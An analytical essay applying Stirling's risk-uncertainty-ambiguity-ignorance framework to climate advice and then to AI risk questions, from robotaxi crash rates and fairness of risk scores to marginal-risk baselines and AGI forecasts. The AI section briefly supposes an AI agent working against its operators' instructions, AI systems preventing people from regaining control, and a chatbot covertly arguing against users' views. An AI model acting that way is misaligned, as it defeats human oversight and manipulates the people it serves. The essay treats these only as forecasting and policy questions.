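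A report can therefore state agreement on some questions and leave others open. Hulme describes three conditions, from the philosopher Boaz Miller, under which agreement is a sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, separate lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the people who agree come from varied backgrounds. The finding that humans are warming the planet does well on the first two. Projections of the Antarctic ice sheet in 2007 did badly on the second, because the models conflicted with recent observations. The IPCC could reasonably treat human-caused warming as settled and leave the future of the ice sheet open.

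The dispute over sea level was mostly about uncertainty in the strict sense. Hulme expects the IPCC to have more trouble as it assesses policies, on which experts also disagree about values. He thinks voting, structured surveys of expert judgement and minority reports may be the only way for it to keep its authority. The IPCC's rules already allow minority reports on its summaries, but its members rarely use them.

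### How the public responds to disagreement

Most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so telling them could help. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested this on 10,527 people. A message that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening made people's estimates of the consensus considerably more accurate. It only slightly raised their own belief in climate change and their worry about it, and did not directly increase their support for public action.

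People also seem to accept whatever figure they are given. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, Kerr and Wilson (2018) told some New Zealand students that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that 63% did. The first group's average estimate rose from 79% to 92%, and the second group's fell from 79% to 67%. Another group read that 97% of food scientists think GM food is safe to eat, a figure Kerr and Wilson chose to match the climate message. Its average estimate rose from 57% to 87%. A false impression of agreement can do harm, as can a false impression of disagreement.

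Reporting disagreement does have drawbacks. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, found that even modest dissent reduced support. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 48 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from studies that presented uncertainty as conflict between scientists. The average effect is small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and put the effect of reported disagreement at −0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average reader from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. Admitting gaps in knowledge, by contrast, slightly improved credibility.

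Numerical ranges also seem fairly safe, since they had only a minor effect on trust in four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*).

The wording of a plural report may therefore matter a good deal. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study of claims that aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease. Readers trusted the source less when half the experts asserted a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. A divided panel on GM crops could apply this result by jointly stating what its disagreement depends on. It could report, without making a recommendation, "We all think GM beet reduces weeds, and whether that is good depends on how much you value farmland birds." The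 experiments do not show how readers would react to such a sentence, and their participants were mostly members of the public rather than ministers.

### Delay and the civil servants

Officials have a more practical complaint about the fourth premise. Stirling recalls that after he and his colleagues mapped science advisers' views on GM crops, a series of British civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in practical policymaking. He eventually presented the results to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible. He writes that she was very positive and immediately saw the value of having the different perspectives laid out for a range of options. He concludes that the obstacle was some of the people around her.

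This account comes from one participant, who published it about a decade later and had a theory to defend. Mowlam had died in 2005 and could not confirm it. Stirling does not describe any decision that she made differently because of the map, and a minister can respond politely to a presentation without acting on it. The civil servants may also have been right to be concerned, since they would have had to turn several rankings into one regulation. Still, the story is a reminder that officials who claim to know what a minister wants may be wrong.

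Stirling argued in 2012 that opening up need not take longer or cost more, and could even streamline decisions. His evidence is mostly his experience of long negotiations on committees that set standards for toxic substances. Reaching consensus can be slow. The IPCC's 2007 assessment took six years and more than 450 lead authors. Oppenheimer and his colleagues suggested shorter reports from small groups, perhaps competing ones.

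Many closed appraisals are quick, and delay can be expensive. Suppose a flood barrier would prevent £1 million of damage a month, and a mapping exercise would cost £200,000 and delay the barrier by three months. The total cost would be £3.2 million. If the exercise might reveal a design worth £20 million more, it pays for itself only if the chance of that is above 16%. If the researchers can finish in one month for the same £200,000, the threshold falls to 6%. The £20 million also depends on framing, because a resident who loves the view of the river would value the designs differently from an insurer. The calculation therefore can't settle whether to open up an appraisal, but a short exercise is easier to justify than a long one.

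### Manufactured doubt

Some organisations want delay. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies responded to research in the early 1950s that linked smoking to lung cancer. The companies hired a public relations firm and paid for real science, much of it on other possible causes of disease, while insisting that nobody had proved the case against cigarettes. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway show that some scientists who had helped the industry later disputed global warming. Oreskes notes in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* that the IPCC had found strong evidence of human influence on the climate by 1995, but the campaign continued.

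On the surface, this looks rather like plural advice. The companies cited qualified experts, pointed to open questions and asked for a fair hearing for both sides. Three differences help to tell the two apart:

- An honest plural adviser explains what should happen under each assumption and what evidence would change the answer. The tobacco companies mostly just asked for more research.
- An honest adviser applies the same standard to every option. The companies demanded proof that cigarettes were dangerous but not proof that they were safe.
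- An honest adviser changes position when the evidence does. The companies denied the link in public for decades after some of their own scientists had accepted it in private.

Outsiders could have noticed the first two differences at the time, but the third became clear only when lawsuits made internal documents public. Ordinary readers may not notice any of them. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that people gave less weight to a dissenter without relevant expertise. But outside a student sample, they largely ignored whether the dissenter had a vested interest.

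Conditional advice can sometimes defeat manufactured doubt by showing how much doubt would be needed to change the decision. Suppose a warning label on cigarettes costs £1 million a year and would save £50 million a year if smoking causes cancer. The label is worthwhile as long as the chance that smoking causes cancer is above 2%. A campaign that lowers a minister's estimate from 99% to 60% should therefore not change the decision. Tobacco companies kept attention away from this threshold by treating proof as the standard.

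The method gives less protection when action is expensive. If the policy costs £20 million instead of £1 million, the threshold is 40%, and a campaign that lowers the minister's estimate from 60% to 30% can stop it. Many climate policies are costly, which may be one reason it was worth paying for campaigns to cast doubt on the science.

Critics can exploit or undermine a closed report too. In *Climate Scientist Questions Consensus Process*, an interview for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Peck (2007) asked Oppenheimer whether sceptics would exploit a fuller account of uncertainty. Oppenheimer fully expected them to, but thought scientists would stop learning if they let this paralyse them. He also pointed out that Bjørn Lomborg, a prominent critic of climate policy, was already using the IPCC's agreed range to argue that sea-level rise was no great problem. Attacks on scientists'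 motives can also weaken a consensus statement. The experiment in *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* found that a message presenting the science as politicised undermined such a statement for nearly all partisans.

Stirling seems to take this objection seriously. In his interview with Kattirtzi, he described his work as challenging power in knowledge, but said he leaves climate science alone. He conceded that perhaps he ought to challenge it too, but he feared the "wider effects" of doing so. That answer is candid and sensible, but advisers on vaccines or nuclear power could also cite the likely public effects to justify restraint. Stirling would need to explain why their worries should count for less than his own.

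### Exercises that create their own public

Other critics within science studies think Stirling's methods are not open enough. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019), in *Remaking Participation in Science and Democracy*, argue that participation exercises help to create the publics, the issues and the kind of democracy they appear to reveal. They object to the assumption that "the public" already exists, with opinions that a well-designed exercise can collect.

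For instance, someone who joins a panel on the shortage of kidneys may never have thought about transplants from pigs. The organisers invite her as a citizen rather than as a patient or a protester, and ask her to score a list of options. The opinion she ends up with is partly a product of the exercise. People who refuse to take part, or who demonstrate outside the hospital instead, do not appear in the results.

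Chilvers and Kearnes credit multicriteria mapping with opening up the issue under discussion, but they think researchers have paid much less attention to the model of democracy built into their methods. A private interview treats people as individuals with preferences, whereas a citizens' panel treats them as people who should reason together. They argue that any map is partial, so its makers should publish what they left out and whom they excluded. They also want researchers to study many forms of participation together, including protest and everyday uses of technology.

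This criticism applies Stirling's first premise to his own methods. It is hard to see how he could reject it, and he partly accepts it, having warned that invited participation can suppress debate. But if every opinion people form during an exercise were merely an artefact of it, neither exercises nor elections could provide evidence of what people value. A more workable response is to compare different designs. If private interviews, a citizens' panel and a study of protesters' own documents all show strong objections to pig kidneys, those objections are probably not an artefact of any one method. Chilvers and Kearnes recommend something similar, citing a 2017 experiment by Rob Bellamy and colleagues that varied the model of democracy in discussions of geoengineering research.

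They offer twelve questions for judging participation, such as how far organisers attend to exclusions, but they don't give the rule that an official with a deadline would need to decide when the answers are good enough.

### When closing down is reasonable

The argument still holds as a default after these objections, but it has exceptions. One is familiar hazards, such as consumer products in normal use, for which Stirling accepts risk-based methods. These hazards have a long record, people agree on what counts as harm, and conditions change slowly. An engineer who has data on thousands of similar brake failures can simply recommend the safer brake. Stirling adds that surprises and excessive averaging can spoil even these assessments. Brakes that are safest on average might be worse on icy mountain roads, so the engineer should check who is likely to use them.

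Emergencies can also justify closing down appraisal. If a batch of baby milk may contain a dangerous bacterium, the food agency should tell shops to remove it today, without first mapping how parents, farmers and retailers frame the problem. The case for closing down is strongest when waiting would cause serious harm and the agency can reverse its action later, and it weakens as the emergency passes. Because officials can find it convenient to prolong an emergency, the agency should set a date for reviewing the decision and record the assumptions it made in a hurry.

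Advisers can also close down when people have already agreed by legitimate means on a rule for deciding. Suppose a parliament has debated how much risk a chemical plant may impose on its neighbours and limited each person's annual risk of death to one in a million. An inspector who finds a risk of one in ten million can report that the plant passes, because parliament has already made the political choice in public. Hulme makes the related point that decisions by courts and parliaments carry authority without unanimity when the procedure is fair and respects dissent.

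Such a rule covers only the questions its drafters considered. A limit on deaths gives the inspector no guidance about a plant that harms nobody but drains a nearby wetland. If she reports only that the plant passes, she has closed a question that parliament never discussed.

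## Which AI risk questions turn on probability and which on ambiguity

A limit on deaths is useful to a plant inspector because everyone agrees that deaths are bad, so she only has to find out how likely they are. Some disputes about AI are also about how likely an outcome is. In others, people would want different things done even if they agreed on every forecast. Confusing the two wastes effort, because a company may run more tests in response to a complaint that isn't about test results.

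### A test that follows from the definitions

A question is ambiguity-dominated if people who agreed on every probability would still disagree about what to do. If they would mostly agree, it is probability-dominated, and trials, accident records or better forecasts can settle most of it.

In Stirling's matrix, strict risk and strict uncertainty both assume agreed outcomes, so people who also agree on the probabilities have little left to argue about. Ambiguity concerns the outcomes themselves, so it remains. Asking whether a dispute would continue if people agreed on the probabilities therefore helps identify ambiguity, but it does not separate risk from uncertainty. Nobody can apply this test under ignorance, because people cannot agree on the probability of an outcome missing from their list.

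People can give different probabilities for the same risk because they define the event differently. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system whose chance of harm is low in any one interaction but high over a year. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm in each conversation and holds a million conversations a year, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. Two regulators could report "one in a million" and "63%" without disagreeing, so people need to agree on the event before they compare probabilities.

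People can also still disagree because they accept different amounts of risk. Two surgeons may agree that a diagnostic tool has a 1% chance of missing a tumour and on how bad that would be, while only one is willing to use it. Stirling's definition of ambiguity does not clearly cover this case, but in practice it belongs under ambiguity because no further forecast would settle the disagreement.

Stirling developed the matrix on energy, chemicals and crops, and this section applies it to AI questions. Others have done parts of this sorting, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. After consulting 272 experts, they judged disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks to be largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle resolve it. They judged disagreement about who is responsible to be largely normative,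 because it depends on questions such as which supplier in a chain should be liable.

*AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) argues that the greatest risks of AI depend on how people define fairness and justice and which downsides they are willing to accept. *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, although people often use AI where nobody can meaningfully quantify that probability. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) makes a similar criticism and adds that any definition of risk reflects a view about whose interests matter.

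### Self-driving cars in familiar cities

Crash rates are about as close as AI comes to risk in the strict sense. In a 2025 Waymo study, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's robotaxis without a human driver against benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. The robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. People agree that serious injuries are bad, police and insurers can count the crashes, and tomorrow's streets in Phoenix will be much like today's. If everyone accepted these figures, few would want to ban the cars on safety grounds.

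Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). At the human rate used in the paper, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive that far without a death. The evidence on the same cars can therefore be fairly sound for injuries and weak for deaths. Heavy snow, a major software update or a city with different driving habits would also move the estimate back towards uncertainty.

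A little ambiguity remains even about injuries. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a safety campaigner could reasonably ask for a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. A taxi driver who expects to lose his job may not care about either comparison.

### Real help for attackers

Whether an AI model gives an attacker real help is mainly a question of uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a type of cyberattack twice, first as if criminals had no useful AI and then with AI in full use, and takes the difference as the risk that AI adds.

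In an invented example, gangs make 1,000 attempts a year to hold small firms' data to ransom. An attempt succeeds if the gang gets in (50%), escapes notice (40%) and locks the files (50%), so 10% of attempts, or 100 a year, succeed. One expert thinks AI raises the chance of getting in to 80%, which gives 160 successful attacks. Another agrees but thinks AI also doubles the number of attempts, which gives 320. The added risk is 60 successful attacks a year on the first view and 220 on the second. Both experts are counting the same thing, and they could narrow the gap with police reports, insurance claims and controlled trials.

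Evidence about rarer and worse attacks is harder to interpret. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The exercise used models from 2023, so it is a poor guide to current ones. Carpenter and colleagues also ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon, or a different way to use the model for mass harm. A government needs to know the chance that a real group tries and succeeds, and role-playing gives only indirect evidence about that.

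Nearly everyone agrees that a deliberate epidemic would be a disaster, so most of the argument is about how likely one is. The test is less conclusive for hacking tools, because they also help defenders find and repair weaknesses. People who agreed on the size of both effects could still disagree about whether fewer bank thefts make up for more attacks on hospitals.

### Escape from human control, and when

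Whether advanced AI systems will escape human control is also a question about probability, but the basis for estimating it is much weaker. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how much language models add to the risk of misuse by starting from a baseline world without them, where analysts can use historical frequencies. It notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

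Some of the apparent disagreement is about words. Suppose two researchers agree on the chance of three events in the next ten years:

- 60% that an AI agent somewhere works against its operators' instructions for a whole day before they stop it
- 20% that some government comes to depend on AI so heavily that it could not switch the systems off without a collapse of public services
- 2% that AI systems permanently prevent people from regaining control

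If a journalist asks two people who agree on every forecast for the chance of "loss of control", one may answer 60% and the other 2%. The journalist could then report a thirtyfold disagreement.

People would disagree about the second event even after agreeing on what the words mean. One minister might see dependence on AI as a loss of control, while another might see it as ordinary, like dependence on electricity. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary people have power partly because economies and states need their labour and consent. If AI removed the need for both, people could lose that power without any AI system disobeying an instruction. Whether this would count as losing control depends on what someone values about having control.

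The question of when human-level AI will arrive has a similar problem, because "human-level" has no settled meaning. A system that proves deep theorems but cannot fix a tap is human-level on some definitions and not on others. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave median dates 69 years apart for machines outperforming people at every task and for the full automation of every occupation, though the two milestones sound alike. Forecasters can remove much of this confusion by describing the exact event they mean. A great deal of uncertainty would remain, so both questions belong mainly in that category.

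### The fairness of risk scores

Many American courts use software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined one such tool, COMPAS, in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. These figures were correct, and so were those of Northpointe, the company behind the tool, which replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups because roughly six in ten of the people labelled higher risk in each group did reoffend.

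Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two kinds of fairness conflict. Her result uses four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
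- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and the number of wrong flags is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

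FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first term can differ between them, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3, a base rate of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 0.47, and a base rate of 0.3 gives 0.20. If each group has 1,000 people, 233 of the 500 who would not reoffend get the high-risk label in the group with the higher base rate, compared with 140 of 700 in the other group.

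A court could insist on a different kind of equality. The table keeps group B, with the base rate of 0.3, as it is and changes the tool for group A, with the base rate of 0.5:

| Group and rule | PPV | FNR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Group A, matching B on PPV and FNR | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Group A, matching B on FNR and FPR | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Group A, matching B on PPV and FPR | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

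Under the first rule, harmless people in group A are more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label as harmless people in group B. The second rule needs a more accurate tool for group A, and it makes the label mean different things for the two groups. A judge who treated all high-risk defendants alike would be harsher, relative to their risk, on those from group B, who are less likely to reoffend. The third rule lets the tool miss 70% of the reoffenders in group A, and their future victims may well belong to group A too.

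*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores without a cut-off. Its first condition is that a score of, say, 30% means a 30% chance of reoffending in both groups. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. No score can satisfy all three unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

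Fairness is therefore a particularly clear case of ambiguity, because people can know every figure in the table, and even each defendant's true probability of reoffending, and still disagree about which rule is fair. Better prediction makes the choice of rule matter less. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates under the first rule fall to 0.10 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 27 percentage points to 6. Such studies also usually count new arrests instead of new crimes, so heavier policing of one district raises its apparent base rate. Better data would help with this separate problem, but it would remove the conflict only if the true rates turned out to be equal.

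*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws a compatible distinction for design in general, between comparisons of what systems can technically do and choices that need deliberation about values. Budish adds that programmers need a definition they can express in code, which pressures lawmakers to supply a single precise one. A court that uses a cut-off has to set it somewhere, so someone will choose between the rules in the table, even without discussing them.

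### The baseline for marginal risk

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. To judge whether a release is acceptable, developers increasingly estimate its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the added risk minimal if a model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

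The answer depends on the baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers don't consistently state which baseline they use.

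Suppose analysts agree that a certain kind of attack would succeed 10 times a year without AI, 12 times with the models of 2023, 30 times with the models anyone can download today, and 33 times after a new release. The marginal risk of the release is 23, 21 or 3 successful attacks a year, depending on the baseline. The analysts already agree on the forecasts, so more testing would not help them choose which figure to report.

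Using today's models as the baseline can hide a large increase in risk that builds up over many releases. If each release adds 10% to the existing number of attacks, none looks alarming, but ten releases raise the total from 30 to 78. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to boiling a frog. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth in risk and says this baseline is especially bad for open-weight models.

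Rival companies make the problem worse. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, the release of either would lead to 20 more attacks a year, and attackers need only one. If each company assumes that the other will release its model, each estimates its own marginal risk as zero, and neither takes responsibility for the 20 attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. According to GovAI, some companies' policies already let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

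The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the idea of marginal risk altogether. It gives the example of a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If ten other laboratories are equally careless, the chance of a pandemic in a given month is 9.6%, and adding this laboratory raises it to 10.5%. It adds almost as much risk as it would alone, so marginal analysis would not excuse it. The comparison works well for accidents that each AI system might cause separately, but less well for instructions that an attacker needs only once, because a second copy adds very little risk.

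Both kinds of baseline have a proper use. A developer who wants to know what one release will change should compare it with what is already available. A government that can regulate every developer should ask how much risk all developers together have added. The dispute is therefore largely about who should be responsible for the total, which is the kind of question Saeri and colleagues call normative.

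### When persuasion is a harm

Researchers can measure how persuasive a chatbot is by asking people for their opinions before and after they use it. Suppose they run two trials on opinions about an economic policy. In the first, a chatbot covertly argues against users' views whenever the policy comes up, and eight weeks of this moves opinion by 1 percentage point. In the second, users know that the chatbot is meant to change their minds, and a single conversation moves opinion by 20 points.

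Someone who measures harm by how far opinions move should worry much more about the open conversation, but anyone who objects to influence without consent should worry more about the covert chatbot, even though it barely worked. The ranking reverses when the measure of harm changes, as it did for air pollution in Ventura County.

A third person might care only whether the arguments were true. A chatbot that can talk a voter out of a well-founded opinion could use the same skill to persuade a smoker to quit. A charity that used a chatbot to raise money would presumably count the extra donations as a benefit, while a donor who later regretted the gift might not. A fourth person might accept all of this from one chatbot among many but object if a single company's chatbot influenced half the country in the same way.

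Applying the law still requires these choices. Fry reports that the AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause "significant harm", so a regulator has to decide whether a sincere argument from a machine that never gets tired is manipulation, and whether a changed vote is a harm.

Some uncertainty also remains, because nobody knows how often chatbots will try to persuade voters. A one-point shift is small for an individual but could decide a close referendum if it reached every voter. Longer experiments could reduce this uncertainty, but they would not settle how a regulator should treat a chatbot that changes many people's minds by openly giving them accurate information.

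### Effects of interacting agents

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price a rare textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other seller's, and the other set its price just below the first's. Each rule was harmless by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round. Starting from $100, the price would pass $23 million, roughly where it peaked, after about 52 rounds.

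AI agents now bargain, buy, write code and send messages on people's behalf, and they increasingly deal with other agents. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that harms such as market distortion can emerge from interactions between models, institutions and users even if none of these is a problem alone. Nobody can give a current example of strict ignorance, because an effect that someone can describe is already a known possibility. Runaway prices, for example, have been a known possibility for years. The worry is about effects that nobody has thought of but that would seem just as simple in hindsight.

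Carpenter and colleagues divide possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They call the difficulty posed by the last group "deep ambiguity"; Stirling's term for it is ignorance. They propose that one team write detailed stories of disasters and that insurance specialists then independently estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

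This process can identify events that no one had imagined, which then become a matter of uncertainty, but it cannot show how many remain unimagined. Few companies have begun it, since Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored most of twelve published company policies near zero on plans for finding unknown risks. White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, doubt that research will ever eliminate this ignorance. They argue that neither developers nor outsiders can fully know how AI systems behave, and that regulators should treat ignorance as a normal condition.

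Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, concludes that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. This is right about rules that name particular harms, but it is a weaker objection to rules that limit damage whatever its cause, such as a spending cap on each agent or a way to disconnect thousands of agents at once. A spending cap, for example, would have limited the loss of anyone whose agent tried to buy the textbook.

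### The cases compared

The placings below refer to the main source of disagreement, and most of the questions contain a little of something else.

| Question | Main condition | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often do self-driving cars injure people in familiar cities? | Risk | The harm is agreed, the record is long and conditions are stable |
| Does a model give attackers real help? | Uncertainty | Most people agree on the harm but not on its probability |
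| Will AI escape human control, and when? | Uncertainty, with some ambiguity | There are no past cases, and "control" and "human-level" have several meanings |
| Is a risk score fair? | Ambiguity | The dispute survives complete data |
| How much risk does an open model add? | Ambiguity | The same forecasts give different answers under different baselines |
| When is persuasion a harm? | Ambiguity | People can accept the measured effects and object to different ones |
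| What unlisted effects will interacting agents have? | Ignorance | Nobody can estimate the probability of an outcome that nobody has described |

A question's classification can change. Several years of good records on AI-assisted ransomware would move that part of the second question towards risk. If a law specified one definition of fairness, a court could treat the fourth question as a matter of measurement, though critics would still dispute the definition.

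### Extreme outcomes

A critic could accept every row of the table and still say that it overemphasizes ambiguity. Almost nobody wants human extinction or a global epidemic, so for the outcomes that matter most, the dispute may be almost entirely about probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes a similar view. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA before the fatal 1986 launch without large statistical trials to support them. It argues that when people cannot avoid a choice, they have to work with rough and contested probabilities.

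Some arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose that delaying a powerful AI system by a year would cause a million deaths by slowing medical research, and that the feared disaster would kill all eight billion people alive. Someone who counts only these lives should favour the delay if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who regards extinction as 100 times worse because they also care about future generations should favour it above 1 in 800,000. Both would want the delay if they agreed that it cut the chance by 1 in 100, and neither would if they agreed on 1 in 10 million. Their difference in values affects the decision only when the reduction lies between the two thresholds, and many people's estimates are well outside that range.

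But the range can be much wider. Someone who counts 100 trillion possible future people should favour the delay at any probability above 1 in 100 million, including the 1 in 10 million estimate that had seemed safely low. Critics call an extreme version of this reasoning "Pascal's mugging", because anyone could block anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reply to those who accept such figures, but it does not help two people who agree that the chance is very small and disagree about how much unborn people count.

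People can also dispute the benefits of going ahead. The million lives in the example count only medical benefits, and others would add the income lost to a delay or subtract the jobs it would preserve. A patient with two years to live has more to lose from a delay than a healthy student does, even if they agree on every probability. They may also disagree about how cautious a government should be. One might accept any gamble with a good enough average result, while the other would not let anyone take a 1% risk of killing everyone, whatever the benefits.

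It also matters who bears the risk. Developers and their investors would receive a large share of the gains, while people in countries with no AI industry would share the danger without having any say. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that risk management is coming to suit the expertise of powerful companies without sufficiently reducing harm. Even a broad list of harms can leave out possible victims. The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts left out harm to AI systems and did not directly include animals. They caution against reading the low ratings for AI welfare as a judgement that it is unimportant.

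Measures against one catastrophe can make another more likely. Suppose a government could allow only three closely supervised companies to build advanced AI. Its advisers agree that this would cut the chance of human extinction from 2% to 1%, but would also concentrate power and so raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 4%. The policy lowers the first risk by one percentage point and raises the second by three, so it is worthwhile only if extinction is more than three times as bad as permanent dictatorship. The advisers may disagree about whether it is, even though they accept the same probabilities.

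## How AI risk appraisals open up or close down

When advisers accept the same probabilities but disagree about a policy, outsiders will learn why only if the advisers report their assumptions. Published appraisals of AI risk vary considerably in how fully they do this, partly because their authors face different demands. A forecaster can publish a range and stop there, but a company with a finished model has to decide whether to release it.

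### A date with conditions attached

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey the institute ran in April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047.

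To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that beat nearly all lawyers and programmers but only average psychotherapists would not qualify. A government worried about programmers' jobs therefore needs a forecast of a different and probably earlier event. A footnote to the same post describes the milestone as exceeding "top human performance", which is an even higher standard.

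The dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts forecast a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the 50% point in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but it suggests that "experts say 2050" is several years too early when quoted without the condition.

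Accounts of other surveys leave out more. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, gave dates for two similar-sounding milestones. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* put the earlier date in its headline. A commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030*, who wanted to show that experts are cautious, cited 2116 for the automation of all jobs, apparently from the same survey. Each closed down the result by emphasizing one date, although the researchers had reported both.

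In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The institute mistakenly reported the average expert's answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of colleagues will choose "slow" answers 30%, and so does one who is 99% sure. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

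The critic also thought the "slow" scenario was too fast because it had AI handling half of freelance software jobs that take a person about eight hours. One of the study's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought slow progress had already happened.

Outsiders could have this argument because the institute publishes its questions in full. It also collects explanations. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers to the first three surveys. Most people will see only the date, but anyone who reads the questions and explanations can see much of the framing.

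Some of the panel's forecasts can already be tested. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, so most of the progress experts expected by December had appeared in under three weeks. This is only a modest reason to suspect that their later dates are also too late, since software tasks are a small part of all non-physical work.

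### Why sceptics and worried forecasters disagree

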